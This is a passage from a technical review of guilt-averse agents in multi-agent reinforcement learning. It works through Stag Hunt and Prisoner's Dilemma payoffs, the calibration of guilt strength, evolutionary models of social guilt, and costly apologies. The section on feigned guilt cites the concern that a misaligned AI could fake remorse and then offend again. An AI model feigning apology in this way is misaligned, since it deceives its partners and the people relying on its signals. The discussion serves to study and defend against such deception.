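| Hare, stag | 30 | 22.5 | −82.5 | −195 |
| Stag, hare | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
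| Hare, hare | 20 | 2.5 | 7.5 | −5 |

At θ = 5, an agent whose partner traps hare gets 7.5 by also trapping hare and 0 by hunting stag, so mutual hare trapping remains an equilibrium. At θ = 10, hunting stag is better whatever the partner does, so mutual stag hunting is the only equilibrium.

Nguyen and colleagues show that, in general, mutual stag hunting is the only pure equilibrium if stag is the better choice whatever the partner chooses. In the notation used earlier, the payoffs are *R* when both hunt stag (40), *T* for trapping hare alone (30), *P* when both trap hare (20) and *S* for hunting stag alone (0). They call these payoffs *h*, *c*, *m* and *g*.

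Against a partner that hunts stag, this is always true. The partner receives *R*, and φ cannot exceed *R*, so hunting stag brings no penalty. It also gives a higher reward than trapping hare, even before the penalty for trapping hare is subtracted.

Against a partner that traps hare, stag is better only if

*S* − θ · max(0, φ − *T*) > *P* − θ · max(0, φ − *P*)

If φ is no higher than *P*, both penalties are zero and the condition fails, because *S* is less than *P*. If φ lies between *P* and *T*, only trapping hare brings a penalty, and the condition becomes θ > (*P* − *S*)/(φ − *P*). If φ is above *T*, both actions bring a penalty, but trapping hare brings one that is larger by θ(*T* − *P*). The condition is then θ > (*P* − *S*)/(*T* − *P*). The two cases combine into one rule, which applies only when φ > *P*:

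θ > (*P* − *S*) / (min(φ, *T*) − *P*)

With the payoffs above, θ must exceed 20/(min(φ, 30) − 20). The next table applies this condition to an agent whose two beliefs are equal.

| Both beliefs | Partner's expected payoff φ | θ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19.7 | no value is enough |
| 0.4 | 20.8 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 22.5 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 24.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.7 | 27.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 31.2 | 2 |

When both beliefs equal *b*, φ is 20 − 10*b* + 30*b*², which is above 20 only if *b* is above 1/3. With lower beliefs, the partner seems to expect no more than the 20 it gets when both trap hare. Trapping hare together then does not let it down, so the guilt penalty is zero however large θ is.

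Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that a higher θ makes cooperation more likely, because it widens the range of φ that satisfies the rule. The gain soon becomes small. Raising θ from 8 to 200 lowers the belief an agent needs from 0.50 to 0.34, and no increase can bring it below 1/3.

Guilt can still help when it leaves the hare equilibrium in place. For an agent whose beliefs are 0.3, φ is 19.7. Without guilt, this agent does better by hunting stag only if the probability that its partner hunts stag is above 2/3. At θ = 1, trapping hare against a stag hunter yields 10.3 instead of 30, and the required probability falls to 0.40. At θ = 200, it falls to about 0.005. The hare equilibrium still exists, but few starting points lead to it. Counting equilibria, as the proof does, therefore understates how much guilt can help a learner.

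Under this rule, the hare equilibrium disappears only if an agent prefers hunting stag alone, for nothing, to trapping hare alongside a partner that also traps hare. A partner that always traps hare would then exploit the agent, collecting 30 a round instead of 20 for as long as the agent's beliefs kept φ high enough.

### What happens when beliefs become accurate

A result by Battigalli and Dufwenberg seems to contradict this proof. In any game with simultaneous moves and no chance events, every pure equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when players are guilt-averse, however large θ is. In the Stag Hunt, if both players trap hare and both know it, each expects 20 and receives 20. Neither is let down, so a player that switched to stag would lose 20 and avoid no guilt.

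The two results differ in how they treat beliefs. Nguyen and colleagues hold φ fixed while comparing actions, whereas Battigalli and Dufwenberg require beliefs to match what the players do in equilibrium. Guilt therefore removes the hare equilibrium only while agents think their partners expect a better outcome than mutual hare trapping.

That period can be short. Suppose two agents start with both beliefs at one half and trap hare together. With De Weerd's update at a learning speed of 0.2, their beliefs fall to 0.40 after one round and 0.32 after two. φ falls to 20.8 and then to 19.9, so by the second round trapping hare together brings no penalty. The penalty can therefore move a pair out of the hare equilibrium only if they react almost at once. A large θ makes such a reaction more likely. At θ = 200, the shaped reward for the first joint round of hare trapping is 20 − 160 = −140.

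The order of moves also matters. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a game in which Ann can stop at once or continue. If she continues, Bob can stop or continue. If he also continues, Ann either shares the money or grabs it. The payoffs below are for one case of their example, with Ann's listed first.

| How the game ends | Ann, Bob |
|---|---|
| Ann stops at once | 2, 2 |
| Bob stops | 0, 1 |
| Ann shares | 3, 3 |
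| Ann grabs | 6, 0 |

Without guilt, Ann would grab at the end, so Bob would stop, and Ann therefore stops at once. Suppose instead that Ann is guilt-averse and that Bob correctly expects her to stop at once, which would give him 2. If the game did reach her last move, grabbing would let him down by 2, so she would rather share if 6 − 2θ < 3, that is, if θ > 1.5. Bob can work this out and would continue, so Ann has reason to continue as well. The inefficient equilibrium disappears even though Bob's initial belief was accurate, because Ann can show him that the game is not going as he expected. Markov games also unfold over time, so guilt may have more effect in them than in a single simultaneous choice.

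Battigalli and Dufwenberg also prove that in a game without chance events, an efficient outcome, meaning one where every other outcome leaves at least one player worse off, can be an equilibrium if θ is high enough. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is such an outcome, but mutual defection also remains an equilibrium when beliefs are accurate.

### Experiments in matrix games

Nguyen and colleagues tested ToMAGA on the 40/30/20/0 Stag Hunt with θ set to 200. They varied two agents' initial probabilities of cooperating, let each pair play for 500 steps, and then measured the first agent's probability of cooperating. The comparison agents had the same guilt sensitivity but never updated *b*₁, their estimate of what the partner expected them to do. ToMAGA pairs cooperated more, and the difference was clearest where both agents started with a low probability of cooperating. The paper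 shows these results only as two colour maps and gives no numbers for the averages or the variation between runs.

Both kinds of agent in this test had guilt and some first-order belief. The comparison therefore shows the value of keeping that belief up to date, but does not separate the effect of guilt from that of ordinary learning. The choice of θ also makes this an extreme test. If φ is 22.5, trapping hare against a stag hunter gives the agent a guilt penalty of 4,500, in a game where no payoff is above 40. These agents learn almost entirely from the penalty, so the colour maps are little guide to the effect of milder guilt.

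In the second experiment, the group test mentioned earlier, randomly matched agents played a milder Stag Hunt with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 1. Some groups contained only ToMAGA agents and others only Pavlov agents. Mixed groups had one ToMAGA agent among Pavlov agents. A Pavlov agent hunts stag with a probability that it raises after both players make the same choice and lowers after they choose differently. The measure was the average common reward over the last 100 rounds.

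Groups of ToMAGA agents earned more than groups of Pavlov agents, and a single ToMAGA agent raised the reward of a small mixed group. These results also appear only in a plot.

The milder game suits guilt unusually well. If both beliefs equal *b*, the partner's expected payoff is 2 + *b* + 2*b*², which exceeds the mutual hare payoff of 2 whenever *b* is above zero. Some value of θ therefore removes the hare equilibrium however pessimistic the agents are, which is not true of the 40/30/20/0 game. In the milder game, θ only has to exceed 1 when both beliefs are one half.

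Pavlov agents are also easy partners for a guilt-averse agent because their rule ignores payoffs, so they never learn that they could earn more by trapping hare while their partner hunts stag. When paired with a steady stag hunter, a Pavlov agent that already hunts stag more than half the time usually matches its partner and becomes more cooperative, while one that hunts stag less often usually fails to match and becomes less cooperative. One helpful agent in a small group is therefore modest evidence that guilt would spread cooperation among partners that pursue their own rewards.

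### Guilt changes the game

Designers often use reward shaping to speed up learning without changing what the agent should ultimately do. Potential-based shaping guarantees this. The designer gives every state *s* a number Ψ(*s*), its potential, and when the agent moves from *s* to a new state *s*′, it receives an extra reward of

*F* = δΨ(*s*′) − Ψ(*s*)

where δ is the discount factor. Over an episode, each potential that the agent gains on entering a state cancels when it leaves. If the potential of every final state is zero, all that remains is −Ψ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does.

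For example, let the potential on a hunting grid be minus the distance to the stag, and ignore discounting. A hunter that starts three squares away gains 1 for each step towards the stag, for a total of 3 in extra reward. If it instead steps away, to four squares, it loses 1, but it gains 4 on its next move if that move catches a hare and ends the episode, which also totals 3. The extra rewards can guide early exploration towards the stag, but they do not make either hunt more rewarding relative to the other.

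Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping of this form leaves a single agent's optimal policies unchanged. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended the result to Markov games with several agents, where potential-based shaping preserves every Nash equilibrium and adds no new ones. They also proved a converse, that a shaping term on state changes without this form may alter the equilibria of some game.

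The guilt penalty does not have this form, since it depends on what the agents did and on what one agent believes the other expected, so it can turn the payoff of 20 for mutual hare trapping into −5. Potential-based shaping could not remove mutual defection as the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, it could at most affect which of the two equilibria the agents learn. Garrido-Merchán accepts that a reward term that induces cooperation may be the right engineering choice, but argues that designers should report it as a change to the problem and not as a faster way of solving it.

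Researchers should judge guilt-averse agents by the environment's rewards, because an agent can raise its shaped reward merely by lowering its estimate of what its partner expected, which benefits no one. The parameter θ affects not only how fast agents learn but also how much of its own payoff an agent will give up for its partner.

### How strong the guilt should be

The payoff table is one guide to choosing θ. In the 40/30/20/0 Stag Hunt, removing the hare equilibrium requires θ above 2 even with the most optimistic beliefs, and above 8 with beliefs of one half.

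Measurements of people suggest much weaker guilt. *Measuring the Willingness to Pay to Avoid Guilt* (Bellemare, Sebald and Strobel, 2010) reports an experiment with a large representative sample of the Dutch population. One player could accept a fixed division of money or let a second player choose between two other divisions. On average, second players would pay between 0.40 and 0.80 euros to avoid letting the first player down by 1 euro, which corresponds to a θ of 0.4 to 0.8. The value of 200 in the matrix-game test is at least 250 times as large.

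Those estimates depend on how the model treats beliefs. People who plan to act generously may also think that others expect generosity of them, which makes guilt look stronger than it is. Accounting for this link lowered the estimate from players who stated their own beliefs from 1.43 to about 0.39. In another version of the experiment, second players learned what the first player actually expected, and the corresponding estimate was 0.79.

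Guilt of human strength would not remove the hare equilibrium, but it could make agents willing to hunt stag with less reliable partners. With φ at 22.5, a θ of 0.4 lowers the required probability that the partner hunts stag from 2/3 to 1/2, and a θ of 0.8 lowers it to 0.39. With θ at 0.8, the pair of simple learners that started at 0.50 would have drifted towards stag instead of hare.

However, an average measured in people may not apply to a different game. Bellemare, Sebald and Suetens (2017), in *Heterogeneous guilt sensitivities and incentive effects*, found that guilt sensitivity varied widely between people. For 60% of them it depended on the size of the stakes, and it fell as the stakes rose. Multiplying every payoff by ten, however, leaves the threshold for θ unchanged. A value measured with small sums of money could therefore overstate people's guilt sensitivity in a game with larger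 rewards and still be too low for the designer's purpose.

Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to derive the strength of guilt directly from human data. They used records of 40 people who repeatedly chose between a safe payoff and a lottery with two equally likely results. Sometimes a person chose for themselves and a partner, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Every few rounds, people rated their happiness from 0 to 100. From these ratings, they estimated how much more a person's happiness fell after a bad result for the partner when the person, rather than the partner, had made the choice. They used this difference, 1.118, as the guilt weight.

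Mehta and Shah then trained two PPO agents that took turns choosing between a safe option and a lottery for both agents. When the lottery left the partner with less than the lottery's average payout, the agent that chose it incurred a penalty equal to the weight times the shortfall. This average replaces φ, so the agents need no belief model. They trained agents with four different weights.

| Guilt weight | Share of safe choices | Welfare | Average guilt penalty per episode |
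|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 22.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 20.4 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.398 | 20.1 | 3.1 |
| 1.118 (fitted) | 0.459 | 18.4 | 2.9 |
| People choosing for two | 0.484 | – | – |

The agents with the fitted weight came closest to the human rate of safe choices, but they also had the lowest welfare, measured as the sum of both agents' returns. Part of the drop in welfare is probably the penalty itself, because the rewards that the agents learn from include it. At a weight of 0.5, the agents chose almost as they had without guilt, yet welfare dropped by 2.3, and the penalty alone came to 2.1. If the welfare figures do include the penalty, it accounts for about two-thirds of the drop at the fitted weight.

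Guilt can nevertheless reduce what people receive on average when a choice involves a lottery. In an example from Battigalli and Dufwenberg, Ann chooses between a safe $5 for Bob and a lottery that gives him $0 or $12 with equal chance. If Bob expects the lottery, he expects $6. With the lottery, he falls $6 short of that half the time, or $3 on average, while with the safe option he always falls $1 short. Ann's own payoff is the same either way, so any amount of guilt leads her to choose the safe option, which gives Bob $1 less on average than the lottery.

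The fitted weight is too uncertain to explain why the agents matched people. Its standard error is 7.39, so a 95% interval runs from about −13 to 16. The one-sided test for a positive effect gives *p* = 0.44, so if guilt had no effect, an estimate at least this large would still occur 44% of the time. The data are equally compatible with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, which produced very different agents. Mehta and Shah acknowledge this uncertainty and treat the number as a starting assumption about the size of the penalty.

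The units are also a problem, because the weight measures happiness points per bad outcome but the agents' penalty multiplies it by an amount of payoff. If people had rated their happiness from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, the same regression would have given a weight of about 0.11. Judging by the results for weights of 0 and 0.5, agents with that weight would have chosen the safe option far less often than people did. Bellemare's estimates avoid this problem because they measure both guilt and its price in euros.

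Mehta and Shah also trained each condition with only one random seed. The 1,000 test episodes per condition show how a trained pair copes with different lotteries, but not how much retraining would change the result. The rise from 0.150 to 0.398 between weights of 0.5 and 1 is large enough to be plausibly an effect of guilt. But the case for the fitted weight rests on the difference between 0.398 and 0.459, which could come from chance differences in training.

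The human data come from Gädeke, Willems and colleagues (2026), who ran the experiment in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* once outside a brain scanner and once inside it. Both times, participants' happiness fell significantly more after a partner's bad result when the participant had made the choice. The emotional effect is therefore much better established than the *p*-value of the fitted weight suggests, but its influence on choices is less clear. Outside the scanner, people chose the lottery slightly less often when a partner was affected. Inside it, their choices for two people did not differ detectably from their choices for themselves alone (*p* = 0.82).

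People in the scanner may therefore have chosen the safe option about half the time because they disliked risk, whether or not anyone else was involved. The artificial agents had no built-in dislike of risk, so the guilt penalty may have made up for its absence. A better target for calibrating guilt would be the difference between how people choose for themselves and another person and how they choose for themselves alone.

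## Preventing the exploitation of guilt-prone agents

Guilt strong enough to stop an agent from exploiting its partner can also leave the agent open to exploitation. This risk exists in the Stag Hunt but is greater in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a partner there earns the most by defecting against a cooperator and so has a reason to look for one.

### The guilt formula in the Prisoner's Dilemma

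The calculations below apply the ToMAGA formula to the donation game used earlier, with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. They do not come from Nguyen and colleagues, who tested only Stag Hunts. The beliefs *b*₀ and *b*₁ now refer to cooperating instead of hunting stag. The partner gains 2 when the agent cooperates and loses 1 when it cooperates itself, so its expected payoff is:

φ = 2*b*₁ − *b*₀

If both beliefs are one half, φ is 0.5, and the agent's shaped rewards are as follows.

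| Agent and partner | Reward from the environment | Partner's let-down | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Defect, cooperate | 2 | 1.5 | 2 − 1.5θ |
| Cooperate, defect | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5θ |

Cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator if θ is above 2/3, and to a defector only if θ is above 2. An agent with θ between these values does best by matching its partner, so guilt turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. An agent with θ above 2 cooperates whatever its partner does, and a partner that always defects gets a payoff of 2 every round at its expense. Human guilt, at a θ of 0.4 to 0.8, is well below 2, but ToMAGA's matrix-game test uses a θ of 200.

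The threshold of 2 changes over time. If the agent cooperates while its partner defects, the agent comes to believe that the partner expects more cooperation, which raises φ. The table uses De Weerd's belief update with a learning speed of 0.2.

| Rounds of cooperating with a defector | *b*₀ | *b*₁ | φ | θ above which the agent cooperates with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
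| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 1.51 | 0.66 |

The threshold eventually falls to 0.5. An agent with θ = 1 would at first defect against a known defector, but two rounds of cooperation, perhaps from random exploration, would change its best reply. From then on, each round in which the defector exploits it strengthens its guilt about ceasing to cooperate. A partner could also cooperate until both beliefs are close to 1 and then start defecting, when the threshold would be about 1 and would begin to fall.

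Battigalli and Dufwenberg's original formula gives even less protection, because it accounts for the partner knowing its own plan. A partner that plans to cooperate expects 2*b*₁ − 1 and receives −1 if the agent defects. A partner that plans to defect expects 2*b*₁ and receives 0. The let-down is 2*b*₁ in both cases, so for a given *b*₁ the agent would feel equally guilty towards a defector and a cooperator. No value of θ would then make it cooperate with cooperators only. Such values exist in ToMAGA only because ToMAGA averages over the partner's possible choices.

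### Making guilt depend on the partner

Adjusting θ alone is therefore an unreliable defence. Evolutionary models of guilt suggest a more robust one, in which guilt depends on how the partner behaves. In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) gave each agent a guilt counter *g* that starts at zero and rises by 1 whenever the agent does something it counts as wrong. When *g* reaches the agent's threshold *G*, the agent can apologise or punish itself. Either response reduces its payoff by γ and lowers the counter by 1. They took the idea from an earlier design for battlefield robots, in which a robot could take no further lethal action once its guilt reached a set level.

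This kind of guilt requires no estimate of what a partner expected. The guilt cost γ also differs from θ in that γ is subtracted from the payoff that determines whether a strategy spreads, whereas ToMAGA's penalty changes only the reward from which the agent learns.

In the main version of the model, an agent either feels guilty after a single defection (*G* = 0) or never does (*G* = ∞). Two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma for Ω rounds, using one of these strategies:

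- A cooperator always cooperates. The model includes a version with guilt and one without, which behave identically because neither ever defects.
- A guiltless defector always defects and never pays for it.
- A persistent defector always defects and pays γ each time it feels guilty.
- A reformer defects in the first round, and once it has felt guilty and paid γ, it cooperates for the remaining rounds.

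The population has 100 agents, any two of which can meet. Occasionally, an agent compares its average payoff with another's and may copy the other's strategy. The probability of copying is 1/(1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is the other agent's average payoff minus its own, so a difference of 1 gives a 73% chance. Very rarely, an agent switches to a random strategy.

These agents switch between ready-made strategies by copying more successful agents, instead of adjusting a policy in response to their own rewards as reinforcement learners do. The model can therefore show which kinds of guilt would survive under such copying, but not whether a reinforcement learner would acquire or keep guilt.

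Pereira and colleagues first studied non-social guilt, which an agent feels after any defection, whatever its partner did. Let *b* now be the benefit of cooperation to the partner and *c* its cost to the cooperator. With *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and ten rounds, a guiltless defector averages 1.8 a round against a reformer, because the reformer cooperates in nine of them. Another reformer in its place would average 0.9 − γ/10. The defector also does better than a reformer against other defectors, so guiltless defection wins at any guilt cost γ, and it always took over the population in the simulations.

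With social guilt, an agent feels guilty only if its partner cooperated or also took the guilt penalty γ for defecting. A reformer that meets a guiltless defector now takes no penalty and keeps defecting, so both get 0. When two reformers meet, both defect in the first round and take the penalty. Each sees that the other has taken it, and they cooperate in the remaining rounds.

### How much guilt should cost

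To compare two strategies, Pereira and colleagues asked which one earns more when each makes up half the population. That strategy is risk-dominant, and in a large population a single agent using it is more likely to take over from the other strategy than the reverse. Social reformers are risk-dominant over both kinds of defector if

*c* < γ < (Ω − 1)(*b* − *c*)

With *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and Ω = 10, the guilt cost must be between 1 and 9. The table shows the average payoff per round at the three costs Pereira and colleagues used as examples.

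| Pairing, with social guilt | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1.1 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformer with reformer | 0.85 | 0.79 | −0.10 |
| Reformer with persistent defector | −0.95 | −1.01 | −1.90 |
| Persistent defector with reformer | 1.30 | 0.70 | −8.20 |
| Persistent defector with its own kind | −0.50 | −1.10 | −10.00 |
| Guiltless defector with reformer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guiltless defectors set the upper limit on γ. When two reformers play each other, each gains *b* − *c* in every round after the first, or 9 in total, and loses γ once. If γ is 10, each ends up with less than the 0 that a guiltless defector gets against another.

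Persistent defectors set the lower limit on γ. In every round after the first, such an agent saves *c* by refusing to cooperate but loses γ to guilt. If γ is below *c*, it loses less by defecting than by cooperating. Giving up γ also convinces reformers that the agent feels guilty, so they go on cooperating with it. At γ = 0.5, a persistent defector gets 1.30 a round from a reformer, while a second reformer would get 0.85.

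In the simulations, reformers were the most common strategy over a much narrower range of γ, from about 1.0 to 1.5 at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2 and from about 1.0 to 5.0 at a ratio of 4. The inequality compares reformers only with defectors, but reformers also compete with unconditional cooperators, who never incur the guilt cost. When γ exceeds *c*, cooperators are risk-dominant over reformers, and guiltless defectors then exploit the cooperators. The best guilt cost is therefore only slightly above *c*, high enough to deter persistent defectors without giving cooperators much of an advantage.

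More tolerant agents do worse. If an agent responds to guilt only after defecting *G* + 1 times, the upper limit falls to (Ω − *G* − 1)(*b* − *c*). With *G* = 5 and ten rounds, the limit is 4(*b* − *c*) instead of 9(*b* − *c*), and two reformers cooperate only in the last four rounds. A longer game supports more guilt because the agents have more rounds in which to make up for the payoff they lose to guilt.

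A designer could add the same condition to ToMAGA by applying the guilt penalty only if the partner cooperated or showed guilt. If φ stays at 0.5, the agent would cooperate with a known cooperator when θ is above 2/3 and would never cooperate with a known guiltless defector. However, an agent usually has to act before it knows its partner's choice. If it thinks a guiltless partner will cooperate with probability *q*, it does better to cooperate when *q* is above 1/(1.5θ). This threshold is about 67% for θ = 1 and 0.3% for θ = 200, so a partner could still exploit an extremely guilt-averse agent by cooperating occasionally.

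The agent would also need a way to observe its partner's guilt. Nguyen and colleagues assumed that a guilt-averse agent does not know whether its partner is also guilt-averse. ToMAGA's penalty is only part of the agent's own training calculation, so its partner cannot observe it.

### The price of watching for guilt

Pereira and colleagues let agents observe guilt at no cost. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025) added a social cost, γₛ, for showing guilt or checking whether a partner feels it. It also put social and non-social guilt in the same population, with six strategies: cooperators, guiltless defectors, and social and non-social versions of both persistent defectors and reformers.

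For social reformers to be risk-dominant over every kind of persistent or guiltless defector, three conditions must hold:

- γ + γₛ > *c*, against social persistent defectors;
- (Ω − 1)γ − γₛ > (Ω − 1)*c*, against non-social persistent defectors;
- γ + (Ω + 1)γₛ < (Ω − 1)(*b* − *c*), against guiltless defectors.

The third condition is the most sensitive to the social cost, γₛ. A social reformer incurs γₛ once when it meets another reformer, but in every round against a guiltless defector, because it keeps checking for guilt that never appears. With *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and ten rounds, a guilt cost can meet all three conditions only if γₛ is below 0.72, or 72% of the cost of a single act of cooperation.

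The preprint, *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023), is the better source of payoffs for rebuilding the model. The payoff table in the journal version applies the social cost to some non-social agents, which contradicts the definition of their strategy.

Social guilt is not secure even when the three conditions hold. The next table gives the average payoff per round to the strategy in each row, with a guilt cost of 1.1 and a social cost of 0.1.

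| | With social reformer | With non-social reformer | With guiltless defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social reformer | 0.78 | 0.78 | −0.10 |
| Non-social reformer | 0.79 | 0.79 | −1.01 |
| Guiltless defector | 0 | 1.80 | 0 |

In a population made up entirely of social reformers, an agent that stops checking whether its partners feel guilt avoids the social cost and loses nothing, because they all do. Non-social reformers, which don't check, can therefore spread. Once they are common, a guiltless defector earns 1.80 a round against them, more than twice what non-social reformers earn from each other, so guiltless defectors take over.

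Social reformers can then return, because they cooperate with each other but not with guiltless defectors. A lone social reformer among guiltless defectors earns −0.10 a round, while the defectors earn 0. In a population of 100, social reformers earn more than the defectors only when there are at least 13 of them, so the first few have to spread by chance.

The simulations of a well-mixed population, in which every agent can meet every other, agree with this analysis. Social guilt was most common when γ was close to *c* and the social cost was small. Non-social guilt had an advantage over social guilt whenever checking had a cost, but it did not evolve because guiltless defectors always eliminated it.

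The cycle also matters for designers. When every agent in a system is well behaved, an operator could save money on computation by removing the agents' ability to detect bad partners, and would see no harm until a defector arrived.

### How networks protect guilt

Agents often deal with the same few partners, so Cimpeanu and colleagues also placed them on two kinds of network: a square lattice of 900 agents, each with four neighbours, and a scale-free network of 1,000 agents, who also averaged four neighbours, though a few agents, called hubs, had many more. Agents played only with their neighbours, added up their payoffs, and could copy only a neighbour's strategy. Each simulation ran for a million steps. The results are averages over 30 runs per setting on the lattice and 200 on scale-free networks.

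On the lattice with *b* = 2 and a social cost of 0 or 0.1, social reformers dominated for guilt costs from about 1 to 8. With *b* = 4, unconditional cooperators dominated over a wide range of guilt costs, and social reformers took over when the guilt cost was high. Non-social guilt survived at some settings and did best on scale-free networks with *b* = 4, where it was common at almost all costs and overall cooperation was higher than on the lattice.

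A simple calculation shows how a network can protect agents that do not check their partners. When a straight border on the lattice separates a cluster of one strategy from a cluster of guiltless defectors, each agent at the border has three neighbours of its own kind and one of the other. The table compares the total scores of two agents facing each other across the border, again with a guilt cost of 1.1 and a social cost of 0.1.

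| Strategy facing the defectors | *b* = 2: its score | *b* = 2: defector's score | *b* = 4: its score | *b* = 4: defector's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Non-social reformer | 1.4 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| Social reformer | 2.2 | 0 | 7.6 | 0 |

At *b* = 4, the defector has only one neighbour to exploit, while the non-social reformer has three that cooperate with it. The reformer scores so much higher that a defector comparing the two scores would copy the reformer about 96% of the time. In a well-mixed population split equally between the two strategies, the defectors would average 1.80 a round and the reformers 0.79, because every defector could exploit every reformer.

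At *b* = 2, non-social reformers lose ground along such a border, so they need other strategies around them, such as social reformers that keep defectors away from the cluster's interior. Cimpeanu and colleagues found guilt-prone agents surviving in mixed clusters with each other and with unconditional cooperators.

Some of the cooperation on these networks arises without guilt. Cooperators without guilt also beat defectors along the border at *b* = 4, and by a wider margin than non-social reformers do. Guilt matters more at *b* = 2, where these cooperators only tie with defectors but social reformers clearly beat them.

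The protection also depends on agents being unable to choose whom they meet. On a fixed network, a defector surrounded by other defectors cannot find new agents to exploit. Agents that train or trade with randomly assigned partners are closer to the well-mixed case, in which only social guilt survived.

### Feigned guilt and costly apologies

All of these models assume that agents recognise guilt correctly and that no agent can show guilt without giving something up. In *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, a Science News article about the 2025 study, the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock questioned how well these assumptions carry over to AI, pointing out that for a present-day chatbot, "it's basically free for it to say I'm sorry". People cannot see inside the system, so a misaligned AI could feign remorse and then offend again. It is hard to say what an AI could verifiably give up, other than money.

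The objection is serious because it removes the lower limit on the guilt cost. An agent that can show guilt without a penalty is a persistent defector with γ = 0. In the ten-round game above, it would average 1.80 a round against social reformers, who average 0.79 with each other when their guilt cost is 1.1.

In *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) studied fakers in an earlier model, based on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one agent defects, it gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. After each round there is a 95% chance of another, so a game lasts 20 rounds on average. Agents do the opposite of what they intended 1% of the time.

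Such mistakes are disastrous for a grim trigger, an agent that cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Guilt-prone agents play the same way, except that they apologise after defecting by accident and forgive partners that apologise. Fakers always defect and always apologise. Their apologies convince a guilt-prone partner with probability *p*, whereas sincere apologies always convince it.

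An apology that requires effort can distinguish agents that intend to cooperate from those that plan to exploit forgiveness again. *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* (O'Connor, 2016) gives the example of Bob, who is paid one cupcake a day to work in a cupcake factory and steals an extra one. To be forgiven, he offers to clean the whole factory. This is worth doing if he intends to keep the job for years, but not if he plans to steal another cupcake the next day and would have to clean the factory again.

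The same reasoning gives the minimum payoff an agent must lose by apologising if perfect fakers are to be deterred. If *p* is 1 and there are no accidental errors, a faker gets 3 in every round, minus the loss from apologising, while two guilt-prone agents get 2 each. Each apology therefore has to reduce the faker's payoff by more than 1 to make faking unprofitable. If *p* is 0.95, a faker's apology fails once in 20 attempts on average, and its partner then stops cooperating, so a much smaller loss is enough. Rosenstock and O'Connor found that the minimum loss also falls as interactions get longer.

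A larger payoff penalty for apologising is not always better, because it also applies to sincere agents. Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations to measure how often a population ended up guilt-prone and how often it ended up defecting. Guilt evolved most often with a penalty of 0.4 at *p* = 0.95, and with a penalty of 0.2 at *p* = 0.9. When fakers were easier to detect than at *p* = 0.9, any penalty made guilt less likely to evolve. Increasing the penalty for fakers alone always made guilt more likely to evolve. Unconditional defection remained stable throughout, so even a well-chosen penalty does not guarantee that guilt will spread.

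These results partly answer Rosenstock's later objection. They support the worry about verbal apologies, since fakers earn 3 a round and honest agents earn 2 when an apology costs nothing and always convinces. But they also show that people would not need to read an AI system's internal state perfectly, because even a 5% chance of catching each false apology greatly lowers the apology cost needed to deter fakers.

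For learning agents, the penalty must also reduce the reward they are trained to maximise, because giving up points in a game is a loss only if the agent's training counts those points. Its partner must also be able to verify the loss, which it could do if the environment deducted the points and reported the deduction to both agents.

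## Other emotional signals, from unfairness to displayed emotion

Guilt is one of several emotions that researchers have tried to build into agents. An emotion can be a term in the agent's reward, an internal state that changes how the agent learns or chooses, or a display that others can read. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland et al., 2018) similarly distinguishes emotions that affect how efficiently an agent learns from emotions that serve as social signals. A partner can observe a display directly but can only infer a reward term or an internal state from the agent's actions.

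### Inequity aversion

An inequity-averse agent loses utility when it earns more or less than others. Hughes and colleagues built such agents in 2018 from a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed for people in 1999. In a group of *N* agents, the utility of agent *i*, which earns *r*ᵢ, is:

*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0)

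Both sums run over the other agents. The weight α measures how much the agent dislikes earning less than others, and β how much it dislikes earning more. Suppose an agent in a group of five earns 6 while the others earn 10, 6, 2 and 2. It trails one agent by 4 and leads two agents by 4 each, so its utility is 6 − α − 2β.

Hughes and colleagues loosely call the β term guilt, but it differs from guilt aversion because it depends on what others earned, not what they expected. The agent therefore needs to know others' rewards but doesn't need to model their beliefs. When both agents trap hare, each gets 20 and neither incurs an inequity penalty, even if both had expected more. Inequity aversion of any strength thus leaves the hare equilibrium in place, whereas guilt aversion can remove it while expectations stay high.

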